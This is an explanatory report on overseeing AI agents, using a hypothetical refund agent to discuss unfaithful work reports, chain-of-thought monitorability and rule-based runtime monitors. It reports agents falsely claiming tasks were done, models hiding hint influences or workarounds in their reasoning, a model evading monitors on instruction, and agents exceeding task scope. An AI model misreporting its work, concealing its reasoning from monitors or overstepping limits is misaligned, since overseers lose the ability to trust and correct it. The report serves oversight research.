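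Real coding sessions show a similar problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with records of the work. In 162 reports, or 37%, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the 37% isn't an estimate for coding agents in general.

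The false claims often accompanied real work. Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version. Dealing with such a claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time. The refund agent could likewise cite a real payment confirmation for another order.

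Outright false reports seem to be much rarer on small tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 coding-agent configurations in small repositories where a shortcut could make the job look finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never took the shortcut and then claimed the job was done. The test covered only this kind of false report, while Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in longer and messier sessions. Both results can be right if agents rarely fake a whole job but often claim more than they have checked.

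Admissions of failure deserve more trust than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents on building other agents, and all nine unsupported reports were claims of completion. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but it had never run that version. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure contradicted the record, though with so few reports the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%. The retailer could reasonably pass cases marked "not resolved" straight to staff and concentrate its checks on those marked "resolved".

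### What self-checks can do

Self-checks are still worth running because they use few tokens. Song estimates that a fresh review uses about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical working session. A single instruction can also make reports more honest. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on coding tasks whose tests contradicted one another. When it was told not to change the tests and to report if they couldn't all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without the instruction to report this, it declared the job done in 4 of 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem in each. Twelve runs of one small model can't show that the instruction would work as well elsewhere.

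Self-checks work best when a tool supplies evidence. In an example from Li and Cai, an agent had to convert a budget of 20,000 yuan to dollars and set it. It requested the conversion but, in the same step, set the budget to 20,000 dollars. When the conversion tool returned 2,857.14, the agent noticed the mismatch and corrected the budget. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) trained models to use such evidence to diagnose a failed tool call and propose a corrected one, which significantly improved recovery. *ReGRPO* (2026) accepts a training example only if the model's reflection draws on the text of the failed result. These methods need a visible failure, but the refund agent sees none when it pays the $20 shipping charge separately.

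ReflectPO also trains agents to recover from mistakes that no tool reports. It returns the agent to a saved point in a failed run, adds a hint from a stronger model and rewards the agent if the new attempt ends better. The text used to update the model's weights omits the hint, so the agent learns to manage without it. Training raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Recovery improved less. The agent recovered from roughly a fifth of its wrong steps, only 2.5 percentage points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

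If self-checks help for these reasons, much of their benefit comes from outside the agent, through test results, tool outputs, or the hints and rewards used in training. Advani's results fit this view. In a third set of tasks, telecom support, the simulated customer could check the state of the device, and false successes fell to 3% of failures. Telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways, so the customer's checks may not explain the whole difference.

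Outside information is only part of the explanation. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the ratings became much more accurate in a new conversation, even though it added no evidence about the code. Access to evidence isn't enough either. Li and Cai also tested CRITIC, which has a model use tools to criticise its own work. It raised the overall score by only 1.1 points for the smaller Qwen3 model and lowered it by 1.0 for the larger one.

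Many of the false work reports came from agents that already had the records contradicting them. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra those reports and records and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%. When it had to compare each claim with the records, using a list of common discrepancies, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers measured these results against their own annotations, which may share some of the detector's mistakes. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a separate program that compares every "refund issued" message with the payment ledger, whether or not the agent thinks a check is necessary.

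## What an agent's written reasoning shows and leaves out

A program that compares the refund agent's messages with the payment ledger will catch a refund that never went through, but it won't show why the agent approved a claim it should have refused. Suppose the policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer asks for one 40 days after buying a coat and 20 days after receiving it, and the agent pays. The log shows an order lookup, a policy lookup and a payment, just as it would for a valid claim. But before paying, the agent may have written "delivered 20 days ago, so within the 30-day window", which would show a reader that it counted from the delivery date instead of the purchase date.

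That line comes from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Overseers value this text because a monitor can read it before the payment goes out, and because it may include a reason that isn't in the payment record. How much the text helps depends on whether it includes what actually led to the decision.

### The case for reading it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, is the best-known statement of the case for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Its main argument is based on how transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, compute. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and within one pass results move only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has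 to write it down as a token and read it back on the next pass. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass must therefore go through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. The refund agent might need to write out its steps to add up nine payments across three orders, but not to recognise that a torn coat is damaged.

People may not be able to understand an agent's written reasoning, since a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because the models learned to write from human language and tend to use words as people do.

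Models also often write out reasoning when the task doesn't require it. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after reading a malicious page. Korbak and colleagues think training could weaken this tendency, so they consider it less dependable than models' need to use written reasoning as working memory.

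They also argue that developers usually reward only the final result when training reasoning models, so the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning text look acceptable. The text can therefore contain intentions that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

Korbak and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that monitors can catch more misbehaviour by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models, where monitors that read the reasoning, with or without the actions, did substantially better on average than monitors that had only the actions and final outputs. The advantage depends on the kind of failure, because highly destructive actions are usually incriminating on their own, whereas a subtle failure can look like an honest mistake. If the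 refund agent deletes the customer database, the failure is clear without its reasoning, but a wrong $80 refund looks the same whether the agent misread the policy or wanted to end the conversation.

### Faithfulness, legibility and coverage

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what caused the decision. It is legible if a reader can follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains the reasoning needed to reach the output. Suppose the refund agent writes that a coat arrived torn six days ago and that the policy allows a refund. This text is legible and covers the decision. But if the agent would have refused a less insistent customer, the text isn't faithful, because it doesn't mention the customer's insistence. Text can also have coverage without being legible, like a full explanation in dense shorthand, or be legible without coverage, like the single word "Approve".

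Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation without checking that it is faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because that would require fully reading the model's internal computation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore measure only legibility and coverage. A second model scores the written reasoning from 0 to 4 on each. For legibility, 0 means gibberish or the wrong language, 2 means only some parts make sense, and 4 means the text is easy to follow throughout. For coverage, 0 means none of the necessary steps appear, 3 means most do, and 4 means a reader with the user's expertise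 could reach the same output without adding any substantial step.

The Google DeepMind researchers first checked that the scores fell when they degraded the text. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language sharply lowered legibility, and deleting paragraphs lowered coverage. They then scored five models on difficult exam questions and puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99.8% of the maximum for legibility and 99.4% for coverage. Qwen3 235B had the lowest averages, at 97.3% and 95.3%.

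These high scores apply to a narrow set of cases. Emmons and colleagues kept only tasks that were hard enough to require written reasoning and that the model solved, since confused reasoning about a problem beyond the model would reflect its ability more than its transparency. That suits their purpose, but it excludes failures, and the retailer most needs to understand the refunds the agent gets wrong. The tasks were also single problems rather than weeks of case work. High scores also don't show that the reasoning is correct, because the rubric gives full marks to muddled reasoning that a reader can follow.

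### What the hint experiments found

To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

An early version of *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) placed a black square beside the right answers in a set of examples, then beside one option in the real question. Among the models without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, mentioning the square in 3% of the cases where it switched to the marked option. Three reasoning models mentioned it in 17%, 25% and 35% of such cases.

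Anthropic's experiments later in 2025 used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer than those that did, so detail was not a sign of candor. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more often but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

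Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint appeared to change the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate barely varied with model size, but it depends heavily on the method. Classifying the same texts differently gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed.

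How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those that said the model had chosen a particular answer in an earlier conversation. That should concern anyone running an agent for weeks, because the agent's context is full of its own earlier decisions. If the refund agent approves a claim mainly because it approved ten similar ones, it may cite only the policy in its reasoning.

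*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint test counts every omission as unfaithful, which assumes that a model's computation can be translated neatly into a step-by-step account. A text that leaves out one influence can still describe others accurately. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, without planted hints.

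### Whether necessary reasoning must be visible

The hints in Anthropic's tests were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* tested whether harder clues would leave more trace in the written reasoning. METR gave three models maths problems they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took several steps to solve.

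METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness, counting a text as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step from the clue to the answer. In one of METR's invented examples, a model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is false, but the text shows the whole calculation, so a monitor could work out where the answer came from.

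By this standard, the written reasoning was almost always informative when the model needed to reason in writing. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model had plausibly hidden both the clue and the steps. A separate detector, which read the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with trivial clues, even though the models often didn't mention those.

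To get enough usable runs, METR had to use unnatural prompts that made the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. The detector's task was also fairly easy, because copying an answer looks very different from solving a hard problem, and it would be harder to tell a careless refund from an overgenerous one.

The results support the claim that if a model can't do something without writing, some trace of it will usually appear in the text, but they don't show that everything affecting the decision will appear. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that a model's reasoning can leave out an influence on its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. For example, the refund agent may have to write out a sum of nine payments but never mention a customer's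 angry tone, even though the tone makes approval more likely.

### Measuring monitorability

Because faithfulness is so hard to establish, Baker and colleagues proposed concentrating on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer a property of an agent's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. OpenAI measures this with a set of tests by Guan and colleagues (2025). An agent performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the agent did, and a grader supplies the correct answer. The tests ask three kinds of question:

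- whether a change to the agent's environment, such as an added hint, influenced its answer
- which steps the agent took, on problems with only a few valid solutions
- whether the result has a certain property, such as code that cheats its tests

The questions about influence are the hardest to grade, because an agent might have given the same answer without the hint. Guan and colleagues compare how often the answer occurs in each condition. Let p₁ be its frequency with the hint and p₀ its frequency without. The share of hinted answers that must be due to the hint is then at least

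(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the refund agent approves a borderline claim 80% of the time when the customer mentions a supervisor's earlier promise, and 20% of the time otherwise. Then at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 75%, of the approvals with the remark depended on it. If the agent cites the promise in its reasoning for only 30% of all approvals with the remark, it discloses the influence in at most 0.3 / 0.75, or 40%, of the approvals that depended on it. The retailer could run this comparison in its test system without knowing anything about the model's internals, but the results would only show how the agent tends to behave and wouldn't explain any single refund.

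The overall score, g-mean², is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. On these tests, models generally became easier to monitor as they wrote longer reasoning.

### What weakens the signal

An agent's written reasoning can become a less reliable guide to its decisions if developers grade that reasoning during training. A model that loses reward for writing about a forbidden shortcut can learn to stop taking the shortcut, or only to stop writing about it. If the retailer's supplier rewarded reasoning that cited the returns policy, the refund agent might cite the policy before every payment, including payments it would have made regardless of the policy. A monitor that looked for policy citations would find nothing wrong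 with those payments.

The pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues add that people who see the reasoning may rate it without meaning to, and that repeatedly using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks could favour models whose reasoning reveals less. They allow that some forms of training on the reasoning might make models reason more safely, which could be worth a small loss of monitorability.

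Other changes leave less reasoning to read. A penalty on length encourages a model to skip steps, and heavy training on results alone can make its language drift from ordinary English. Some newer designs do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that never become text. OpenAI's Astra uses one such technique, a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the method so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

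Models can make many decisions without written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on judging the tone of a text and on school-level maths, deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning depended more on their steps. Most refund decisions are closer to judging tone than to solving a competition maths problem, so the retailer can't rely much on the argument from working memory for routine claims.

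### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned overall, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. It released Astra with monitoring of all outside use that involves tools.

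Much of the public summary covers tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. Astra sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text.

For an ordinary business, the results without such instructions matter more. According to the system card, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter texts, some of them empty, that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote at length, but not in every test. In one test that added a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning as if it had reached them independently. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a workaround as normal tidying of the code, while Sol was more likely to call it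 a way round the restriction.

Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than Sol's. In the health test, for instance, Astra's answers acknowledged the influence more often. But this didn't make up for its weaker reasoning, and monitors with access to everything still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI measured how well models can control their written reasoning by asking them to follow arbitrary instructions about it, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. Following such an instruction isn't deception, but a model that can change its reasoning on request could also change it for other reasons, which makes its text weaker evidence.

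The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, with no written reasoning, has a 50% chance of solving competition maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. The figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis, put Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and plausibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is more than twice Sol's figure. Astra therefore needs written reasoning for fewer tasks than Sol does.

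OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra gained so much control over its text. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training, and quite confident that the new architecture isn't responsible. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, as did its ability to work without written reasoning. If OpenAI is right, avoiding the known training mistakes isn't enough to keep reasoning readable. The company says that further losses of this size would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking at alternatives, including monitoring a model's internal activations.

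### What reaches the operator

A retailer may never receive an agent's full reasoning, because suppliers can provide only a summary or the final answer. In Young's tests, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. The keyword search was crude, but its errors are unlikely to account for such a large gap. A supervisor who reads only the refund agent's closing messages would miss most of what the reasoning shows.

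Summaries of the reasoning can also be missing. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% were missing from long simulated cybersecurity runs. The institute's researchers could generally follow Astra's full reasoning, though it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases. They also had preliminary evidence that it became less legible in later turns of a task. If that holds for customer service, the refund agent's reasoning would be hardest to read in the long cases that most need review. The retailer should at least have the scaffold count empty and missing reasoning records, so that a monitor doesn't treat them as a sign that nothing is wrong.

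### Honest reasoning from a false premise

Even a complete and faithful text can lead a reader to approve a bad decision, because the agent can reason correctly from a wrong premise. When the refund agent writes "delivered 20 days ago, so within the 30-day window", it may be stating exactly why it paid. The premise is wrong, but there's no bad intention for a monitor to find. The same is true if the agent relies on an old note and writes "no photo needed while the upload is down", or writes "$490 is under the limit" after a summary has dropped the rule about shipping costs.

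Mistakes of this kind can do serious harm. The UK institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then acted outside their permitted scope. If the models believed this, their reasoning was honest, and a monitor that accepted it would have judged the actions harmless.

A drifted goal can be just as hard to see. If the agent's main aim has become ending the conversation quickly, it might write "the customer is upset and the amount is small, so a refund resolves this", which many people would accept as good service. Asking the agent for its goal may not help, since an agent can name the right goal without fully acting on it, as the trading experiments showed. An agent can also mention a rule and still break it. In every run in a subset of the UK institute's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra considered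 the limits of the task in its reasoning, yet it often went beyond them.

A monitor therefore has to check the premises as well as the logic. It could extract each factual statement from the reasoning and compare it with the order record, the current policy or the list of supervisor approvals. For the late coat claim, the monitor could block the payment using only the purchase date and the policy, even if the agent wrote nothing. The reasoning also shows the cause of the mistake, so staff can look for other claims where the agent counted from the delivery date.

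## What an external monitor observes and how fixed rules check it

Most of the facts a monitor needs to check a refund exist outside the agent, because every refund passes through systems that keep their own records. A program can compare those records with fixed rules in milliseconds and always gives the same result for the same records, but it can only check what somebody has written as a rule.

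### The records one refund leaves

Suppose the refund agent decides to refund a customer $180 for a torn coat. Several systems can record the refund on its way from the model's output to the customer's bank account.

| Point | Record | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The reasoning and the request for a $180 refund | The agent (the scaffold stores the text) |
| Tool call | The tool's name and exact arguments, such as order, amount and account | The scaffold |
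| Permission | The credential or approval that allowed the call | The authorisation server |
| Network traffic | The destination and time of the message to the payment service | The network gateway |
| Effect | The payment or the rejection | The payment processor |
| State | The order's status before and after | The order database |
| Outcome | A complaint, a bank dispute or an inspection of the returned coat | The customer, the bank or warehouse staff |

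Even if the scaffold stores the agent's reasoning perfectly, the stored text shows only what the agent wrote. If the agent can set an order's status in the database, a status of "refunded" is also partly the agent's own claim. The outcome comes last, sometimes weeks after the payment, but it may be the only record that shows whether the decision was right, since no earlier record would show that the returned coat wasn't torn.

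A monitor also has to distinguish attempts from effects. If the payment service rejects a refund, the attempt belongs in the audit history even though no money moved. But a monitor that treats the blocked attempt as a permanent violation would reject later, legitimate requests. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, builds the distinction between attempts and effects into AgenticRV, a monitoring system for agents.

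### Why independent records carry more weight

An agent that wrongly concludes that a supervisor has approved a refund will probably log the approval too. Because the log then contains the same mistake, a monitor can detect it only by comparing the log with a record from another system.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window, which establishes only that the interface logged a click under the user's account. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server, which issues approvals, has no approval for that email. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim.

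For another email in the same case, the server's approval includes the recipient and a digital fingerprint of the attachment, and the gateway computed the same fingerprint on delivery. An approval has to be this specific to be useful. If a supervisor's approval didn't specify the order and the amount, the refund agent could use approval for $600 on one order to pay $600 on another.

Digital signatures can reveal later edits to a log, but not events that nobody recorded. The retailer therefore has to check that every refund in the agent's log has a ledger entry and that every refund in the ledger has a log entry. A refund that appears only in the ledger would mean the agent's log has a gap. If a necessary record is missing altogether, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", so missing evidence doesn't count as evidence of compliance.

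An agent's own log can be evidence against it, so *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) goes too far in calling an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". Agents' admissions of failure were more reliable than their claims of success, and a log that shows a refund without an identity check is a good reason to investigate.

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The safer design gives write access only to the runtime and uses storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. When there are several agents, someone also has to keep their records consistent, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this to whoever operates the software that coordinates them.

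Cost limits how much a company can record. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, warn that logging every model call and reasoning step could become impractical for a bank, and that the data is often spread across companies that don't share it. They recommend recording more where the stakes are higher. The retailer's 6,000 monthly cases of 20 steps each produce only about 120,000 steps, so it can afford to keep every tool call. The prompts take far more space because each repeats the history before it, but the retailer can store each new piece of text once.

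### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule removes an ability altogether. The refund agent never needs to delete orders or edit the returns policy, so its credentials shouldn't allow either. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as you would for a junior operator, but restricting its authority as you would for an untrusted service account. Removing an ability doesn't work when the action is sometimes right, such as paying a refund.

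For those actions, a rule can set conditions on the individual call. Rules in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) have three parts: a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers the rule, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Some conditions require the monitor to look something up. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) encodes a shop's rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The monitor looks up the original payment method in the shop's records, since the agent's history may not include it.

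Other rules depend on what happened earlier. Kamath and colleagues also require an identity check before the agent opens an order. The check must have succeeded and the verified person must own the order, so a call to the identity tool alone doesn't satisfy the rule.

A running total adds up amounts across actions. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is within the single-purchase limit, but together they come to $270, which is over the daily limit. A monitor that receives only one purchase at a time can't detect this, however accurate it is.

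All these rules need facts that the agent can't invent. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. The retailer would have to be stricter about users' messages, because a customer can confirm that they want a refund, but their claim that a supervisor promised one doesn't count as approval.

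### A sequence rule as a state machine

Checking the rule "no refund before identity is verified" takes very little memory. A state machine can enforce it by tracking one current state and changing it when certain events occur.

| Current state | Event | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Identity check succeeds | Record it | Verified |
| Unverified | Refund request | Block | Unverified |
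| Verified | Refund request | Allow | Verified |
| Verified | Conversation ends | Record it | Unverified |

After blocking a refund, the machine stays in the unverified state, so the agent can still verify the customer and try again. The machine also returns to that state when the conversation ends, so a note from week one that a customer has proved their identity can't authorize a refund in week three.

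Now suppose a customer returns a coat and a pair of boots from one order. The $500 limit covers everything paid on the order, including shipping. The agent has no supervisor's approval and takes these steps:

| Step | Action | State after the step | Payment under $500? | Total paid on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the returns policy | Unverified | No payment | $0 |
| 2 | Verifies the customer's identity | Verified | No payment | $0 |
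| 3 | Refunds the coat, $310 | Verified | Yes | $310 |
| 4 | Refunds the boots, $170 | Verified | Yes | $480 |
| 5 | Refunds the shipping, $40 | Verified | Yes | $520 |

The state machine and the limit on single payments both allow every step, but the total breaks the spending rule at step 5. The state machine stores whether the customer is verified, but nothing about money. Formal languages for such rules can have the same limitation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes that the basic logic for rules about past events cannot add numbers, so rules about totals need an extension or a different language.

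Let S be the amount already paid on the order and x the proposed payment. The missing rule is to allow the payment only if

S + x ≤ 500

or if a supervisor has approved the new total. At step 5, S is $480 and x is $40, so the monitor holds the payment and asks a supervisor.

The retailer should calculate the total from the payment ledger immediately before each payment, because an earlier check can be out of date. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a program compares a customer's past losses of $210,000 with a $250,000 limit and lets the application through. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing repeats the check. The retailer also has to process payments on the same order one at a time. Otherwise, if the agent requested the boots and shipping refunds simultaneously, both checks could count only the $310 already in the ledger and allow the payments.

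A monitor also needs to track the state of each case separately. In one of Ferrando's tests, an agent needed approval for an incident before it could send a report about it. When the monitor's records didn't show which incident an approval belonged to, it allowed a report about one incident based on approval for another. When the monitor didn't receive the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports in the test. The rule was the same throughout, so all the errors came from gaps in what the monitor could observe.

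### What tests of these monitors found

Engineers used runtime verification, which checks a running program against formal rules, long before language models. Wang and colleagues believe that AgentSpec was the first framework to enforce customisable rules on language-model agents this way. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the intended flaw. The researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the results are little evidence of how well the rules would catch unfamiliar ones.

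In a second test, AgentSpec also stopped a robot-controlling agent from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions. The share of safe tasks completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with average run times of 10 to 25 seconds.

Later systems do more to help the agent find a permitted action. Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, checks each tool call before it runs and has the model generate another if the call would break a rule. On the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the encoded rules 93.0% of the time without Agent-C, and GPT-5 did so 91.9% of the time. Both reached 100% with it, as the design guarantees. They also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, rising from 76.5% to 80.5% for Sonnet and from 71.0% to 73.6% for GPT-5. Agent-C added more delay than AgentSpec. With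 the open model Qwen3-32B, it increased the average time for retail and airline tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) uses Claude Opus 5 to translate written manuals into rules about the order of calls, their arguments and unfinished duties. When MENTOR blocks a call, it names the rule and suggests a permitted next step. On 57 retail tasks, MENTOR raised the share that GPT-5.4 mini got right in all five attempts from 21% to 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose only from 23% to 26%, which could be chance. Monitors that offered less guidance did worse, often because agents repeated the same blocked call.

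Blocking can also turn a hidden failure into a visible one. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), many failures on airline tasks left the database wrong without producing an error message. Adding fixed checks before each change gave the agent a rejection it could respond to, and raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an older model, from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Ferrando tested how monitors complement each other on 34 scripted tool requests, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked the order of events and another checked the content and destination of reports. Each missed two unsafe requests on its own, but together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. In a separate speed test, eight very simple monitors added less than a millisecond to a tool call. These results show that the software works as intended, but not how often a real agent would make unsafe requests, because the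 test was scripted.

### What rules miss

Claude Sonnet 4.5, when run with Agent-C, broke none of the encoded rules but still failed about one in five retail tasks. This kind of guarantee covers only the rules someone has supplied, and holds only if those rules are correct.

These rules are hard to write because they can easily be too narrow or too broad. In tests by Wang and colleagues, rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87.3% of the risky code in new cases, but some protected only the files named in o1's examples and missed similar ones. For the robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The retailer could likewise write a rule that protects customers' card numbers but not their home addresses, or one that bans every refund without a photograph, even though some faults don't show in photographs.

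Most of these rules also cover only tool calls, so they wouldn't catch a mistaken promise like the one that cost Air Canada money. Anand and colleagues say MENTOR isn't suitable for work that involves talking to people, because it can't ensure that what the agent writes is correct.

Bad judgment within the limits is even harder to catch. If the agent verifies a customer and then pays $80 to the original card for a coat that the customer clearly tore after weeks of wear, every rule in this section allows the payment. If such payments became common, a rule on total daily refunds might show that spending had risen, but not which refunds were wrong. Finding those requires a person or a model to compare the claim with the evidence, or a later record such as the warehouse inspection. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly point out that relying on constraints alone assumes people can predict the failures.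 The retailer therefore needs to record more than its current rules check, or it won't be able to investigate a problem it hadn't anticipated.

### When to intervene

Whether a monitor should act before an action, during a run or afterwards depends mainly on whether the retailer can undo the action.

Before the agent acts, the monitor can allow the action, block it or ask a person. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, uses these three responses for every proposed tool call. For the refund agent, the monitor might allow the $180 coat refund, ask a supervisor about the $520 total and block any attempt to delete an order. The best time to check payments and messages to customers is before they go out, because they are difficult or impossible to take back. Asking a person works only if they see the relevant history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that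 highlighting a payment's recipient is enough when the recipient is the problem, but not when the problem comes from earlier actions. A supervisor who sees only "$40 for shipping" will probably approve it, so the request should also show the $480 already paid.

Asking the agent to reconsider is a weaker option. *RATION* (2026) blocks calls that break explicit rules, but when an agent exceeds a threshold for expected activity, it holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It raises the threshold by half after each prompt to avoid constant interruptions, so after three prompts the threshold is more than three times its original value. An agent with a mistaken belief could confirm its decision each time, for the same reasons that self-checks are unreliable.

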